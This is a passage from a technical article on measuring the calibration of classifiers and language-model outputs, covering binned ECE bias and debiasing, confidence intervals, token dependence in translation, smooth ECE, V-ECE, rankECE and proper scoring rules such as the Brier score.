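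The inflation shrinks as the true error grows. If a system at confidence 0.8 is right only half the time, its ECE on 100 answers in ten bins averages 30.3 points, close to the true 30. If it is right 75% of the time, its ECE averages about 12 points instead of 5. A perfectly calibrated system would average 10 on the same test, so the real 5-point difference between the two systems appears as less than 2 points. Small test sets therefore distort comparisons most when the systems are already fairly well calibrated.

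### Subtracting the noise

For squared gaps, the noise has a simple correction, which meteorologists published in 2012 and Kumar and colleagues analyzed. With *N* for the number of predictions in the whole test set, it is

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left[\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr)^2-\frac{\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr)}{|B_m|-1}\right]$$

The subtracted term estimates the squared gap that chance alone would produce. If a bin has ten predictions with confidence 0.8 and seven are right, the squared gap is 0.010 and the correction is 0.7 × 0.3 / 9 = 0.023, so the bin contributes −0.013. Negative contributions like this one offset positive ones from other bins, so over many calibrated bins the contributions average out to 0.

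This is also why the debiased estimator needs less data. Without the correction, each bin adds a small upward bias, so the total bias grows in proportion to the number of bins, *M*. The correction leaves only random errors, which partly cancel and so grow with √*M*. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of predictions needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows at these same rates, apart from logarithmic factors. Going from 1 bin to 100 therefore multiplies the requirement by roughly 100 for the plain estimator and 10 for the debiased one. The proof assumes that no bin is nearly empty.

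Ordinary ECE has no such formula, so Kumar and colleagues suggested a simulation that adds random noise of the appropriate size to each bin's accuracy, recomputes the ECE many times, and subtracts the average increase from the original ECE. On ImageNet, the corrected estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the ECE from the full data, especially with few images or 100 bins. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic, and it can leave much of the bias in place. If a system is perfectly calibrated, the observed gaps are entirely noise. Adding the same amount of noise again doubles their variance and multiplies the average gap by √2, so an ECE of 10.1 points rises to 14.3. Subtracting the increase of 4.2 leaves 5.9 points, although the true ECE is 0.

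A simpler safeguard is to estimate the ECE that a calibrated system would have received. The evaluator keeps the confidences, replaces each label with a random one that is 1 with probability equal to the confidence, and computes the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range that chance alone produces on this test set with these bins. If the real ECE lies inside that range, the test gives no clear evidence of miscalibration.

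ECE can rise with the number of bins because errors cancel less or because noise increases, and the same baseline helps to tell these apart. In the ImageNet experiment, a perfectly calibrated model measured with 100 bins would score roughly 2 points on the square root of the squared measure. Unless the published figures were corrected for this, noise explains part of the rise.

Neither correction does anything about cancellation. A debiased figure with few bins will tend to be too low.

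### How many bins, and where to put them

Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put both errors into one bound. For *M* equal-width bins, the average distance between ECE and the true calibration error is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{M}+\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{N}}$$

The first term accounts for the detail lost within bins, and the second accounts for noise. *L* limits how steeply accuracy can change with confidence, so at *L* = 1, a rise of 0.1 in confidence changes accuracy by at most 0.1. The bound is smallest when the number of bins grows in proportion to the cube root of the test set size. It then shrinks in inverse proportion to that cube root, so halving it takes eight times as much data. The bound scales the same way for equal-count bins, which each hold the same number of predictions.

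The bound is too loose to use as an error bar. With *L* = 1 and 10,000 predictions, it is lowest at about 49 bins, where it still allows an error of 12 points. An evaluator also cannot check the assumption about *L* from the data, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that without some assumption, no estimator can reliably recover the squared version of the calibration error from a finite sample.

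Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers to describe the spread of confidences and the accuracy at each confidence. They then treated the curves as the truth and drew artificial test sets from them, so they knew the true error and could compute each estimator's bias directly. They measured error as the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, not as the average absolute gap.

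Standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins could overestimate or underestimate the true calibration error, and the best number of bins increased with the size of the test set. With 200 predictions, a measured ECE of 12 points could correspond to a true error of 5 or 8 points, depending on how the confidences were distributed. In a separate simulation, reliably detecting a true error of 2 points required more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500 predictions, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

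Equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins on all three image collections, partly for a reason that applies only when gaps are squared. A calibrated bin adds *p*(1 − *p*)/*N* to the squared error on average, however few predictions it holds, where *p* is the bin's confidence and *N* is the total number of predictions. A nearly empty bin around 0.5 therefore adds about thirteen times as much noise as a crowded bin around 0.98, and equal-width binning leaves several bins nearly empty when most confidences are high. In ordinary ECE, a bin's noise grows with the square root of its size, so sparse bins add less noise, and the main benefit of equal-count bins is that they divide the crowded region more finely.

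Roelofs and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing the number of bins. The procedure starts with two equal-count bins and adds one at a time until accuracy falls from one bin to the next higher one, then goes back to the previous number. They reasoned that a sensible system is right more often when it is more confident, so a fall is probably noise. On the artificial data, the rule's average bias was 0.35 points in absolute terms, compared with 0.50 for the debiased estimator with 15 equal-count bins. When they used ECE to choose among three recalibration methods, the rule led to the best choice for seven of the ten classifiers, and the standard estimate did so for three. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated systems, because the rule did not find the best number of bins, which was four or fewer.

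The rule is still in use, and *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) applies it to all its measurements of language models. But its central assumption is less safe for language models than for image classifiers. In the example with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89, accuracy falls from the first of two bins to the second, so the rule returns to a single bin and gives an ECE of 0. Something similar could happen with token labels, since the later fragments of a wrong word often have high confidence.

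Confidences that a model states in words need different treatment, because they cluster on a few round numbers. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly gave values such as 90, 95 and 100 when answering the multiple-choice questions of the MMLU benchmark. Its ECE differed by up to about 13%, in relative terms, between 10 and 20 bins. For example, suppose half the answers have confidence 0.95 and are right 97% of the time, and half have confidence 1 and are right 98% of the time. Ten bins put them together, so the two errors cancel and the ECE is 0. Twenty bins can separate them and give an ECE of 2 points, but only if 0.95 is assigned to the bin below it. Equal-count bins don't help, because they may split identical confidences at random. A natural solution is to give every common value its own group, so that errors at different values can't cancel.

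### Confidence intervals

An interval around the ECE would show how much of it could be chance. The usual method is the bootstrap, which draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the ECE, and repeats this many times. For well-calibrated systems, this goes wrong for the same reason as the simulated correction. The original sample contains noise, and resampling adds more. If a perfectly calibrated system has a measured ECE of 10 points on 100 answers, the bootstrap values will center on roughly 14, and hardly any will come near the true value of 0. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), which reports bootstrap intervals for a smoothed calibration error, warns that these intervals may not even contain the estimate.

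In *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error*, Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) derived intervals that avoid this problem for the squared version of the metric. They take every pair of predictions in the same bin and multiply the two errors, where an error is the label minus the confidence. In a calibrated bin the products average 0, because the two errors are independent and each averages 0. Using pairs avoids the noise that comes from multiplying an error by itself. The average product has a different sampling distribution for calibrated and miscalibrated systems, and the method accounts for both.

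In simulations with 100 predictions, the new 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals contained it much less often when the true error was small. A model that predicts Alzheimer's disease had an estimated error of 4.5 points. Its bootstrap interval ran from 3.0 to 11.3, which suggested miscalibration, but the new interval ran from 0 to 8.3, which did not rule out perfect calibration.

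Sun and colleagues also tested four language models on the 100 business ethics questions in MMLU, using stated confidences. Ordinary ECE with 20 bins was 37.3 points for Llama-2-7B, 13.9 for Llama-3-8B, 9.0 for Qwen3-8B and 7.2 for Qwen3-14B. Only Llama-2 was significantly miscalibrated, but the other three may also be miscalibrated, since only large errors can be detected with 100 questions. The intervals are also less well justified here than in the simulations, because the theory assumes confidences spread over the whole range, and stated confidences cluster.

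Another assumption is that the system has not trained on the test questions. When Sun and colleagues evaluated an image classifier on its own training data, the calibration error was close to 0 because the model had learned to give the right labels with near certainty. Developers of large language models often can't rule out that the test questions were in the training data.

### Tokens near 1

Inference ECE on a translation test set is less precise than the tens of thousands of tokens suggest. One reason is that token probabilities in generated text cluster near 1. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to ECE, points out that when most confidences are high, the last few bins carry nearly all the weight.

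If 85% of a system's tokens fall in the top bin, from 0.9 to 1, a gap of 2 points there adds 1.7 points to the ECE. A bin from 0.4 to 0.5 with 1% of the tokens adds only 0.3 points, even if its gap is 30 points. The ECE is therefore a poor measure of calibration on the uncertain tokens, the ones a user would most want to check.

The top bin is also wide enough for opposite errors to cancel. If half its tokens have confidence 0.92 and are right 97% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 94% of the time, the bin's gap is 0, although each half is off by 5 points. Equal-count bins would separate the two groups. Tokens whose probability rounds to exactly 1 should stay together in one bin, for the same reason that identical stated confidences should.

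### Tokens from the same sentence

Tokens in one sentence are also not independent. Many words will be wrong together if the model misreads the source, and TER will mark many good words as wrong together if the reference is a free translation. In the "turned down" example, both words always got the same label, so the second label added no information about accuracy.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation *ρ* between the errors of two tokens in the same sentence. With *k* tokens per sentence, the variance of an average over all tokens is 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for independent tokens. The test set therefore carries as much information as a smaller number of independent tokens:

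$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A sample of 3,000 sentences with 25 tokens each has 75,000 tokens. If the correlation between tokens in the same sentence is 0.1, dividing by 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4 gives an effective sample size of about 22,000 independent tokens.

| Correlation within a sentence | Equivalent number of independent tokens |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75,000 |
| 0.02 | 50,700 |
| 0.1 | 22,100 |
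| 0.3 | 9,100 |
| 1 | 3,000 |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and an evaluator should estimate it from the data at hand. As *k* grows, the information in one text approaches that of 1/*ρ* independent tokens, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a very long text carries no more information than 10 independent tokens. The 534 test translations per language that Marashian and colleagues used would then carry no more information than 5,340 independent tokens.

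The formula is only a rough guide for ECE, because the effect depends on how many tokens from the same sentence land in the same bin. The top bin may get 21 of a sentence's 25 tokens, which cuts its effective sample size to a third of its token count. A sparse bin that rarely gets two tokens from one sentence loses almost nothing.

The corrections described above also work less well when labels are dependent. The debiased estimator subtracts only the noise expected from independent labels, so some noise remains in the result. Drawing random labels separately for each token also assumes independence, which makes the baseline too low. One possible fix, based on Sun and colleagues' approach, is to use only pairs of tokens from different sentences, whose errors are independent if the sentences are.

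### Resampling by sentence

The evaluator can use the bootstrap to estimate how much an inference ECE would vary between test sets, but must resample whole sentences instead of single tokens.

1. Store the confidence and label of every token together with the number of its sentence.
2. Draw 3,000 sentences at random from the 3,000 in the test set, with replacement, and take all the tokens of each.
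3. Compute the ECE of the drawn tokens.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.

The spread of the resampled values shows the uncertainty, including the effect of dependence, so there is no need to estimate *ρ*. If several sentences come from one document, it is safer to draw whole documents, because a topic or style that causes trouble in one sentence probably does so in the next. Resampling does not remove the bias described earlier. For a well-calibrated system, the resampled values will still be too high on average, so an interval entirely above 0 does not show miscalibration.

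The method works better for comparing two systems. Both should translate the same source sentences, and in each round the evaluator should draw one set of sentences, compute both ECEs on it, and record the difference. Much of the effect of sentences that are hard for both systems then cancels out, as does much of the upward bias if the systems have similar accuracy and similar spreads of confidence. If system A has an ECE of 15.8 points and system B has 14.9, but the middle 95% of the differences run from −0.3 to 2.1, the result is not good evidence that B is better calibrated.

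When a paper reports no confidence intervals, a rough calculation can show how large a difference in ECE must be to stand out from chance. If two systems are overconfident at every confidence level and about 70% of their tokens are right, each system's ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from accuracy. With 22,000 effective tokens, the standard error of each ECE is about 0.3 points, so the difference must exceed about 0.9 points at the usual 95% level. This ignores the precision gained by testing both systems on the same sentences. Treating the 75,000 tokens as independent would lower the threshold to 0.5 points.

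On a test set of that size, a rise from 14.26 to 14.99 points, which the 2020 study of inference ECE found in its deeper model, would be too small to report as a difference. The fall from 14.26 to 5.07 that it found with graduated label smoothing would be much larger than chance could explain.

For benchmarks of separate questions, Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proposes treating differences in calibration error as ties when they are below (*Lε*/*N*)<sup>1/3</sup>, where *ε* is the model's error rate and *L* is defined as before. With *L* = 1, the threshold is 2.2 points for the 14,042 questions of MMLU at an error rate of 15%, and 13.6 points for the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond at 50%. Resampling the actual results is more reliable than using these thresholds, which are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. The theory establishes how fast the threshold falls as data grows but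 not its exact level, and Wang sets the unknown constant to 1.

Resampling sentences doesn't measure variation between training runs. Two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, can differ in calibration by more than the test-set noise. To claim that a training method improves calibration, a developer therefore has to train several models with each method and show that the difference between methods is larger than the variation among models trained with the same method.

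## Measuring calibration without bins

A larger test set reduces the noise in ECE, and narrower bins reduce the cancellation. Both bring the estimate closer to the true calibration error. But the true calibration error can itself jump by almost 50 points when the confidences barely change, and no amount of data fixes this.

### A jump in the definition

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, use two inputs to show that a small change in confidence can cause a large change in the true calibration error. In their example, a system answers two equally common questions, always getting the first wrong and the second right. If it reports a confidence of 0.5 for both, it is perfectly calibrated, because half of its answers at 0.5 are right. If it instead reports 0.49 for the first question and 0.51 for the second, its accuracy is 0 at confidence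 0.49 and 1 at confidence 0.51, so the true calibration error is 49 points. With confidences of 0.499 and 0.501, the error rises to 49.9 points, even though both are closer to the calibrated value of 0.5.

Binned ECE has a similar problem. With an even number of equal-width bins, a boundary falls at 0.5 and separates the two questions, so the ECE is 49 points. With an odd number, both fall in the middle bin and the ECE is 0.

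The 49-point error is defensible, because anyone who reads 0.51 as a 51% chance is badly wrong about an answer that is always right. But the shifted system is also more informative than the one that always reports 0.5, and rounding its confidences to one decimal place would remove the error entirely. A measure that depends this much on the second decimal place can be a poor basis for comparing systems.

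### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose measuring how far the confidences would have to move to become calibrated. Write *f*(*x*) for the confidence the system gives on input *x*, and *g* for any perfectly calibrated set of confidences on the same inputs. The distance from calibration is

$$\mathrm{dCE}(f)=\inf_{g\ \text{calibrated}}\ \mathbb E\,\bigl|f(x)-g(x)\bigr|$$

For the system that reports 0.49 and 0.51, the nearest calibrated confidences are both 0.5, so the distance is 1 point. The true calibration error is never smaller than this distance, so a low error guarantees that the system is close to calibrated. A system with a high error may still be close to calibrated.

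Błasiok and colleagues set three requirements for a good measure. An evaluator should be able to compute it from confidences and labels alone. It should be small when the distance is small and large when the distance is large. It should also need only a reasonable amount of data and computing time. The true calibration error fails the second requirement because of the jump. Binned ECE fails it for the same reason, and also because errors can cancel inside a bin.

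The first requirement makes it impossible to recover the distance exactly. The system described earlier is right 89% of the time at confidence 0.81 and 81% of the time at confidence 0.89, with half its answers at each. If nothing distinguishes the answers at each level, the smallest change that calibrates the system is to report 0.85 for all of them, which moves every confidence by 4 points. But if the inputs differ and each has a fixed outcome, one could take every 100 answers and move four wrong ones from 0.89 down to 0.81 and four right ones from 0.81 up to 0.89. Both levels would then be calibrated, with an average change of only 0.64 points. The confidences and labels are identical in the two cases, so no formula that uses only them can distinguish a distance of 4 points from one of 0.64 or less. Błasiok and colleagues proved that the two distances can differ as much as a number and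 its square, such as 10 points and 1 point, up to constant factors.

They identified three measures that come as close as this limit allows or nearly so. The simplest to state is the smooth calibration error. Give every confidence *c* a weight *w*(*c*) between −1 and 1, and choose the weights to make the following average as large as possible:

$$\mathrm{smCE}=\max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)$$

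where *y<sub>i</sub>* is the correctness label and *w* may not change faster than *c* does. Without that last condition, the weight could switch from −1 at 0.49 to 1 at 0.51, and with unlimited data the result would be the true calibration error. With it, the two weights can differ by at most 0.02, and the result is 0.49 points. The measure is always between half and twice the smallest distance that fits the confidences and labels.

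Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, bound how much a smooth adjustment of the confidences could lower their squared error. If the smooth calibration error is *s*, the possible reduction is between *s*<sup>2</sup> and 2*s*. The error of estimating *s* from *n* independent test predictions shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

For every pair of predictions, the second measure multiplies the two errors (label minus confidence) and gives the product more weight if the confidences are similar. It then averages the weighted products and takes the square root. A weighting function, or kernel, that falls off exponentially with the difference in confidence (the Laplace kernel) meets the requirements, but the bell-shaped Gaussian kernel does not.

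The third method keeps bins but adds the width of the widest one to the ECE. Apart from sampling noise, the sum is an upper limit on the distance. For example, a ten-bin ECE of 4 points means only that the distance is at most 14 points. Narrower bins reduce this addition but increase the sampling noise.

### Smooth ECE

Binned ECE remained more popular than any of these, and Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, suggest that one reason is that people can read it off a reliability diagram. Their alternative also comes with a diagram, which shows a smooth curve instead of a point for each bin. To compute smooth ECE:

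1. Subtract each confidence from its label.
2. At every point *t* between 0 and 1, take a weighted sum of these differences, in which answers with confidences near *t* count most, and divide it by the number of answers.
3. Take the absolute value at each *t* and integrate over the whole range.

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\Bigl|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\Bigr|\,dt$$

The weights *K<sub>σ</sub>* follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the bandwidth. Near 0 and 1, part of the curve would fall outside the range, so Błasiok and Nakkiran fold that part back inside. The folding matters for text generators because their token probabilities are mostly close to 1.

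The bandwidth, which is the width of the smoothing curve, affects the result much as bin width does. A larger bandwidth averages over more distant confidences, so more errors cancel and the measured calibration error is lower. Błasiok and Nakkiran choose the bandwidth at which the measured error equals the bandwidth, so the evaluator doesn't have to set it.

In the earlier example with confidences of 0.81 and 0.89, the errors are +8 and −8 points, and ten-bin ECE is 0. At a bandwidth of 0.01, the two bell curves hardly overlap, and the formula gives 8.0 points. At 0.10, they overlap heavily, and it gives about 2.5. At 0.048, it gives 4.8 points, which equals the bandwidth, so the smooth ECE is 4.8 points. Smooth ECE therefore shows an error where binned ECE is 0, but understates its size.

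As the shift shrinks in the two-question example, smooth ECE falls towards 0 while the true calibration error rises.

| Confidences | True calibration error | Distance from calibration | Smooth calibration error | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 17.4 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 49 | 1 | 0.49 | 6.2 |
| 0.499 and 0.501 | 49.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.0 |

Błasiok and Nakkiran prove that smooth ECE is at least half the distance and at most twice its square root, where the distance is again the smallest one that fits the data. For a distance of 1 point, these bounds allow a smooth ECE anywhere from 0.5 to 20 points. A smooth ECE of 6 points therefore doesn't mean that the average gap or the distance is 6 points.

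Tying the bandwidth to the result also makes smooth ECE understate some errors in badly calibrated systems. If a translation model has a smooth ECE of 15 points, the bell curve has a standard deviation of 0.15, which is wider than a bin in ten-bin ECE. Errors like those at 0.81 and 0.89 would then contribute less than a quarter of their true size.

The names are easy to confuse. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists an older "smooth ECE" with a fixed bandwidth of 0.01, besides the 2024 measure and the smooth calibration error. Abbasli and colleagues report smooth ECE for claims, but their printed formula takes the absolute value separately for each answer. Opposite errors therefore cannot cancel, and a perfectly calibrated system with confidence 0.8 would score 32 points. This is probably a misprint, but anyone who programs the measure from that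 formula will get the wrong number.

### Does the jump matter in practice?

In *How Flawed Is ECE?*, Chidambaram and colleagues (2024) asked how much the discontinuity affects real results. ECE jumps when inputs with different chances of being right share a confidence value and a tiny shift separates them. Their continuous variant, logit-smoothed ECE, adds random noise to the model's logit (the log-odds from which it computes the confidence) and measures the calibration error of the noisy confidences. The noise blurs tiny shifts, so they can no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

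Binned ECE, logit-smoothed ECE and smooth ECE were nearly identical for standard image classifiers tested on CIFAR and ImageNet. Chidambaram and colleagues caution that their evaluation was not comprehensive, but the results suggest that ordinary classifiers do not behave like the two-question example.

Text generators have different confidences, so the result may not carry over. A simple calculation shows where they are exposed. Suppose a calibrated group of answers all has confidence *p*, and a tiny shift separates every right answer from every wrong one. The right answers, a share *p* of the group, are then off by 1 − *p*, and the wrong ones, a share 1 − *p*, are off by *p*. The calibration error jumps from 0 to

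$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$$

This is the largest possible jump for such a group. It is 50 points at a confidence of 0.5, 42 at 0.7, 18 at 0.9 and only 2 at 0.99, so the many tokens with confidence near 1 are the least affected.

When confidence is the share of ten sampled answers that agree, it can only move in steps of 0.1, so a tiny shift cannot occur, even though confidences that take a few middling values look more exposed. For such values, Błasiok and Nakkiran themselves consider separate bins a reasonable alternative to smoothing. Noise and cancellation are therefore probably bigger problems than the jump for most text generators, although a systematic comparison on generated text seems to be missing.

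Studies of language models have begun to report smooth measures alongside ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers models such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adds smoothed reliability diagrams to ten-bin ECE because they do not depend on bin boundaries. *Calibration without Ground Truth* checks its results with equal-width bins, equal-count bins and smooth ECE. It correctly chooses a new bandwidth each time it resamples the data, since the bandwidth depends on the data. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) describes smooth ECE as more precise than ECE but subject to the same major drawbacks.

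### V-ECE: learn a correction, then test it

Two estimators from 2026 take a different route. They keep the ordinary definition of calibration error, jump included, and try to estimate it better.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from the idea that a system is miscalibrated if someone could improve its confidences by looking only at the confidences themselves. The evaluator splits the test set into five parts and learns a correction on four of them. The fifth part shows whether the correction points the right way. Each part takes a turn as the fifth, and the results are averaged:

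$$\text{V-ECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\hat g(c_i)-c_i\bigr)\,(y_i-c_i)$$

Here *ĝ*(*c<sub>i</sub>*) is the confidence after applying a correction learned without answer *i*. The sign is 1 if the correction raises the confidence, −1 if it lowers it and 0 if it leaves it unchanged.

Suppose 100 held-out answers have confidence 0.8 and 70 are right. If the correction lowers the confidence, each right answer contributes −0.2 and each wrong one +0.8. The total is −14 + 24 = 10, so the average is 0.1 per answer, or 10 percentage points, which is the true gap between confidence and accuracy. If the correction mistakenly raises the confidence, the average is −10 points. If 80 of the answers are right, the average is 0 either way.

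A poor correction therefore lowers the estimate instead of inflating it. Binned ECE uses the same answers to find the direction of a gap and to measure its size, so every chance gap counts as a positive error. V-ECE measures the gap on answers that were not used to find its direction, so on average it cannot exceed the true calibration error, except that Berta and colleagues replace a negative final result with 0, which biases the estimate slightly upward for systems that are almost perfectly calibrated.

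For absolute gaps, the formula uses only the direction of the correction, so lowering 0.8 to 0.79 or to 0.5 gives the same estimate. The direction is most likely to be wrong where the gap is small, and there a mistake has little effect on the estimate. For squared gaps, the formula also depends on the correction's size, and the estimates are much worse. In the experiments described next, the median estimate was 84% of the true value for absolute gaps and 37% for squared gaps.

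By default, V-ECE learns its correction by temperature scaling, then adjusts the result with a set of small decision trees. To test it, Berta and colleagues used 176 yes/no classifiers, eight for each of 22 tabular datasets. They fitted a separate model to the relation between confidence and outcome, treated it as the truth and drew new labels from it. This gave them realistic confidences with a known calibration error, with a median of 1.2 points.

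For absolute gaps, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator when it used a simpler correction, a smooth parametric curve. The default version was slightly less accurate, and statistically tied with ordinary ECE on 15 equal-count bins. It was more accurate than smooth ECE, though the comparison is a little unfair because smooth ECE is designed to estimate a different quantity.

V-ECE's clearer advantage was that it overestimated calibration error less often. Its versions came out too high in 13 to 34% of the tests, compared with 69 to 98% for most estimators that learned and measured on the same answers. A V-ECE well above 0 is therefore stronger evidence of miscalibration than a binned ECE of the same size. However, estimators that used the same answers twice were better at ranking the eight models for each dataset by absolute calibration error, which is often what a developer wants to know.

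V-ECE can also be split into overconfidence and underconfidence, which add up to the total. The published definition measures both relative to whichever of two outcomes the system considers more likely. If tokens with confidence 0.3 are right 10% of the time, the predicted outcome is "wrong", with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.9, so the definition counts this as underconfidence. Evaluators of generated text would normally call this overconfidence, so they should split the total by the sign of the correction instead.

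The benchmark contained no text generators. It also tested full probability distributions over at most 26 classes, far fewer than the 50,000 tokens in a vocabulary. For inference ECE, the evaluator would have to keep all tokens of a sentence in the same part of the data. Otherwise an unusual sentence could influence both the correction and the answers used to test it, and the estimate could again be too high.

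### The ranking approach: compare neighbours

In September 2026, Anirban Chatterjee and Rina Foygel Barber proposed a measure with no bins, bandwidth or learned correction in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. (Rank-calibration, which concerns whether less certain answers are worse, is a different idea.) Their measure, rankECE, sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies the errors of each pair of neighbours and averages the products:

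$$\text{rankECE}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(y_i-c_i)\,(y_{i+1}-c_{i+1}),\qquad c_1\le c_2\le\dots\le c_n$$

If a system with confidences near 0.8 is right only 60% of the time, its errors average −0.2, and the products of independent neighbouring errors average 0.04, the square of that gap. If the system is calibrated, the products average 0. Sun and colleagues also multiply pairs of errors, but they use all pairs inside a bin, whereas rankECE in effect uses bins of two answers, the smallest possible.

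The measure estimates the average squared gap, so only its square root can be compared with figures in percentage points. That root still differs from the usual ECE because squaring gives large gaps more weight. The measure itself is, on average, never above the true squared error, and it approaches that error as the test set grows.

The bias of rankECE depends on the number of answers, *n*, and on how erratically the gap between accuracy and confidence changes. Let *V* be the total amount this gap moves up and down as confidence goes from 0 to 1. The average of rankECE is within (*V* + 1)/*n* of the true squared error. If overconfidence rises steadily from 0 to 20 percentage points, *V* is 0.2, so with 1,000 answers the bias is at most 0.0012.

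Chatterjee and Barber also describe a system that alternates between being 20 points overconfident and 20 points underconfident, through 25 cycles. Its true squared error is 0.04. With ten bins, most of the errors cancel within each bin, and the squared estimate without noise is at most 0.016, or 12.6 points. With 10,000 answers, rankECE averages at least 0.0379, or 19.5 points. Few real systems are likely to alternate like this, so the example mainly shows that rankECE does not depend on guessing a suitable bin width.

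Every estimator needs a condition like this, because a test set with only one answer at each confidence can't rule out that tiny differences in confidence determine the outcome, as in the two-question example. Chatterjee and Barber cite a theorem showing that when confidences fill an interval around 0.5, any estimator can be wrong by at least 0.125 on the squared scale, however large the test set is.

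In simulations, rankECE was consistently closer to the true squared error than binned estimates with 10 bins or with numbers of bins that grew with the test set. The same was true for four sentiment classifiers on samples of 100 to 10,000 Amazon reviews, where a debiased binned estimate from the full 50,000 reviews was used as the true value. Both comparisons used the plain binned estimator, which is biased upwards. The debiased estimator was not tested on the smaller samples, so the results do not show that rankECE is better than it.

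Chatterjee and Barber also turn rankECE into a test of perfect calibration and compare it with kernel-based tests, which weight pairs of predictions by how similar their confidences are. In simulations, all the tests kept false alarms to the intended 5%. The large-sample version of the rankECE test detected miscalibration about as often as the best kernel tests, which compare all pairs, and ran orders of magnitude faster.

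Using only neighbours makes the test less sensitive to a uniform gap. For 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8, rankECE varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.16/√1,000, or about 0.005. The squared gap must be about 0.0083 to reach the 5% threshold, so the gap itself must be 9 points. Comparing average confidence with overall accuracy would detect a uniform gap of about 2.5 points on the same data.

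Text generators also violate two of the method's assumptions. The basic formula requires every answer to have a different confidence, but stated confidences repeat, as do token probabilities that round to 1. Chatterjee and Barber extend the formula to handle ties. The method also requires independent answers, but tokens from the same sentence depend on each other. Pairing each token with the nearest one from another sentence would help, but the published threshold for the test would no longer apply.

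### Choosing an estimator

| Method | What it estimates | Direction of bias | Choices to make | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth ECE | A smoothed error tied to the distance from calibration | Below the true calibration error on large samples, raised by noise on small ones | None | More for small errors than for large ones |
| Logit-smoothed ECE | Calibration error after adding noise to the logits | Either way, since the noise itself adds some error | Amount of noise | Logits, or confidences strictly between 0 and 1 |
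| V-ECE | True calibration error | Too low on average | Type of correction and number of parts | Enough to learn the direction of each gap |
| RankECE | Squared calibration error | Too low on average, usually by little | None in the basic version | No ties, and large samples to detect small gaps |

V-ECE and rankECE can still jump when confidences change slightly. In the two-question example with confidences of 0.49 and 0.51, nearly all neighbours in the sorted list have errors of the same sign and size, so the square root of rankECE is about 49 points. V-ECE gives the same figure if its learned correction lowers 0.49 and raises 0.51. Smooth ECE gives 6.2 points. Smooth ECE is therefore better when tiny changes in confidence should have little effect, and V-ECE is better for showing that a system's reported probabilities are wrong.

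There is less reason to replace binned ECE when comparing two versions of a translation model. Equal-count bins did about as well as V-ECE on the 2026 benchmark, and resampling whole sentences shows whether a difference is larger than expected by chance. Reporting smooth ECE as well takes little extra work, and if the two measures rank the versions differently, a reliability diagram should show where the disagreement arises.

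## What a low calibration error leaves out, and scores that capture it

Even an exact measurement of the true calibration error would leave out much of what makes a confidence useful. Take two systems that are each right 70% of the time. System A gives every output a confidence of 0.7. System B gives half of its outputs a confidence of 0.95, and 90% of those are right. It gives the other half 0.45, and 50% of those are right.

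A is perfectly calibrated and B is off by 5 points at both levels, so A has the better ECE (0 against 5 points). But A's user can't tell which outputs to check, while B's user can check the half at 0.45, which contains five of every six errors. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on the confidence of reasoning models, gives this limitation as a reason to report other scores alongside ECE.

### The Brier score and log loss

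Two older scores put B ahead. Both compare the confidence *c<sub>i</sub>* with the label *y<sub>i</sub>* for each output separately and then average:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2,\qquad \text{log loss}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

Lower is better for both the Brier score and log loss. Each right output from A has a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09 and each wrong one has 0.7² = 0.49, so A's Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. B's Brier score is 0.0925 on the half of its outputs where it is more confident and 0.2525 on the other half, which averages 0.1725. B also has a lower log loss, 0.52 compared with A's 0.61.

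Glenn Brier proposed his score in 1950. According to Silva Filho and colleagues, he wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by reporting something other than what they believed. Statisticians call such a score a proper scoring rule. If an output is right with probability *q* and the system reports *c*, the expected Brier score is

$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

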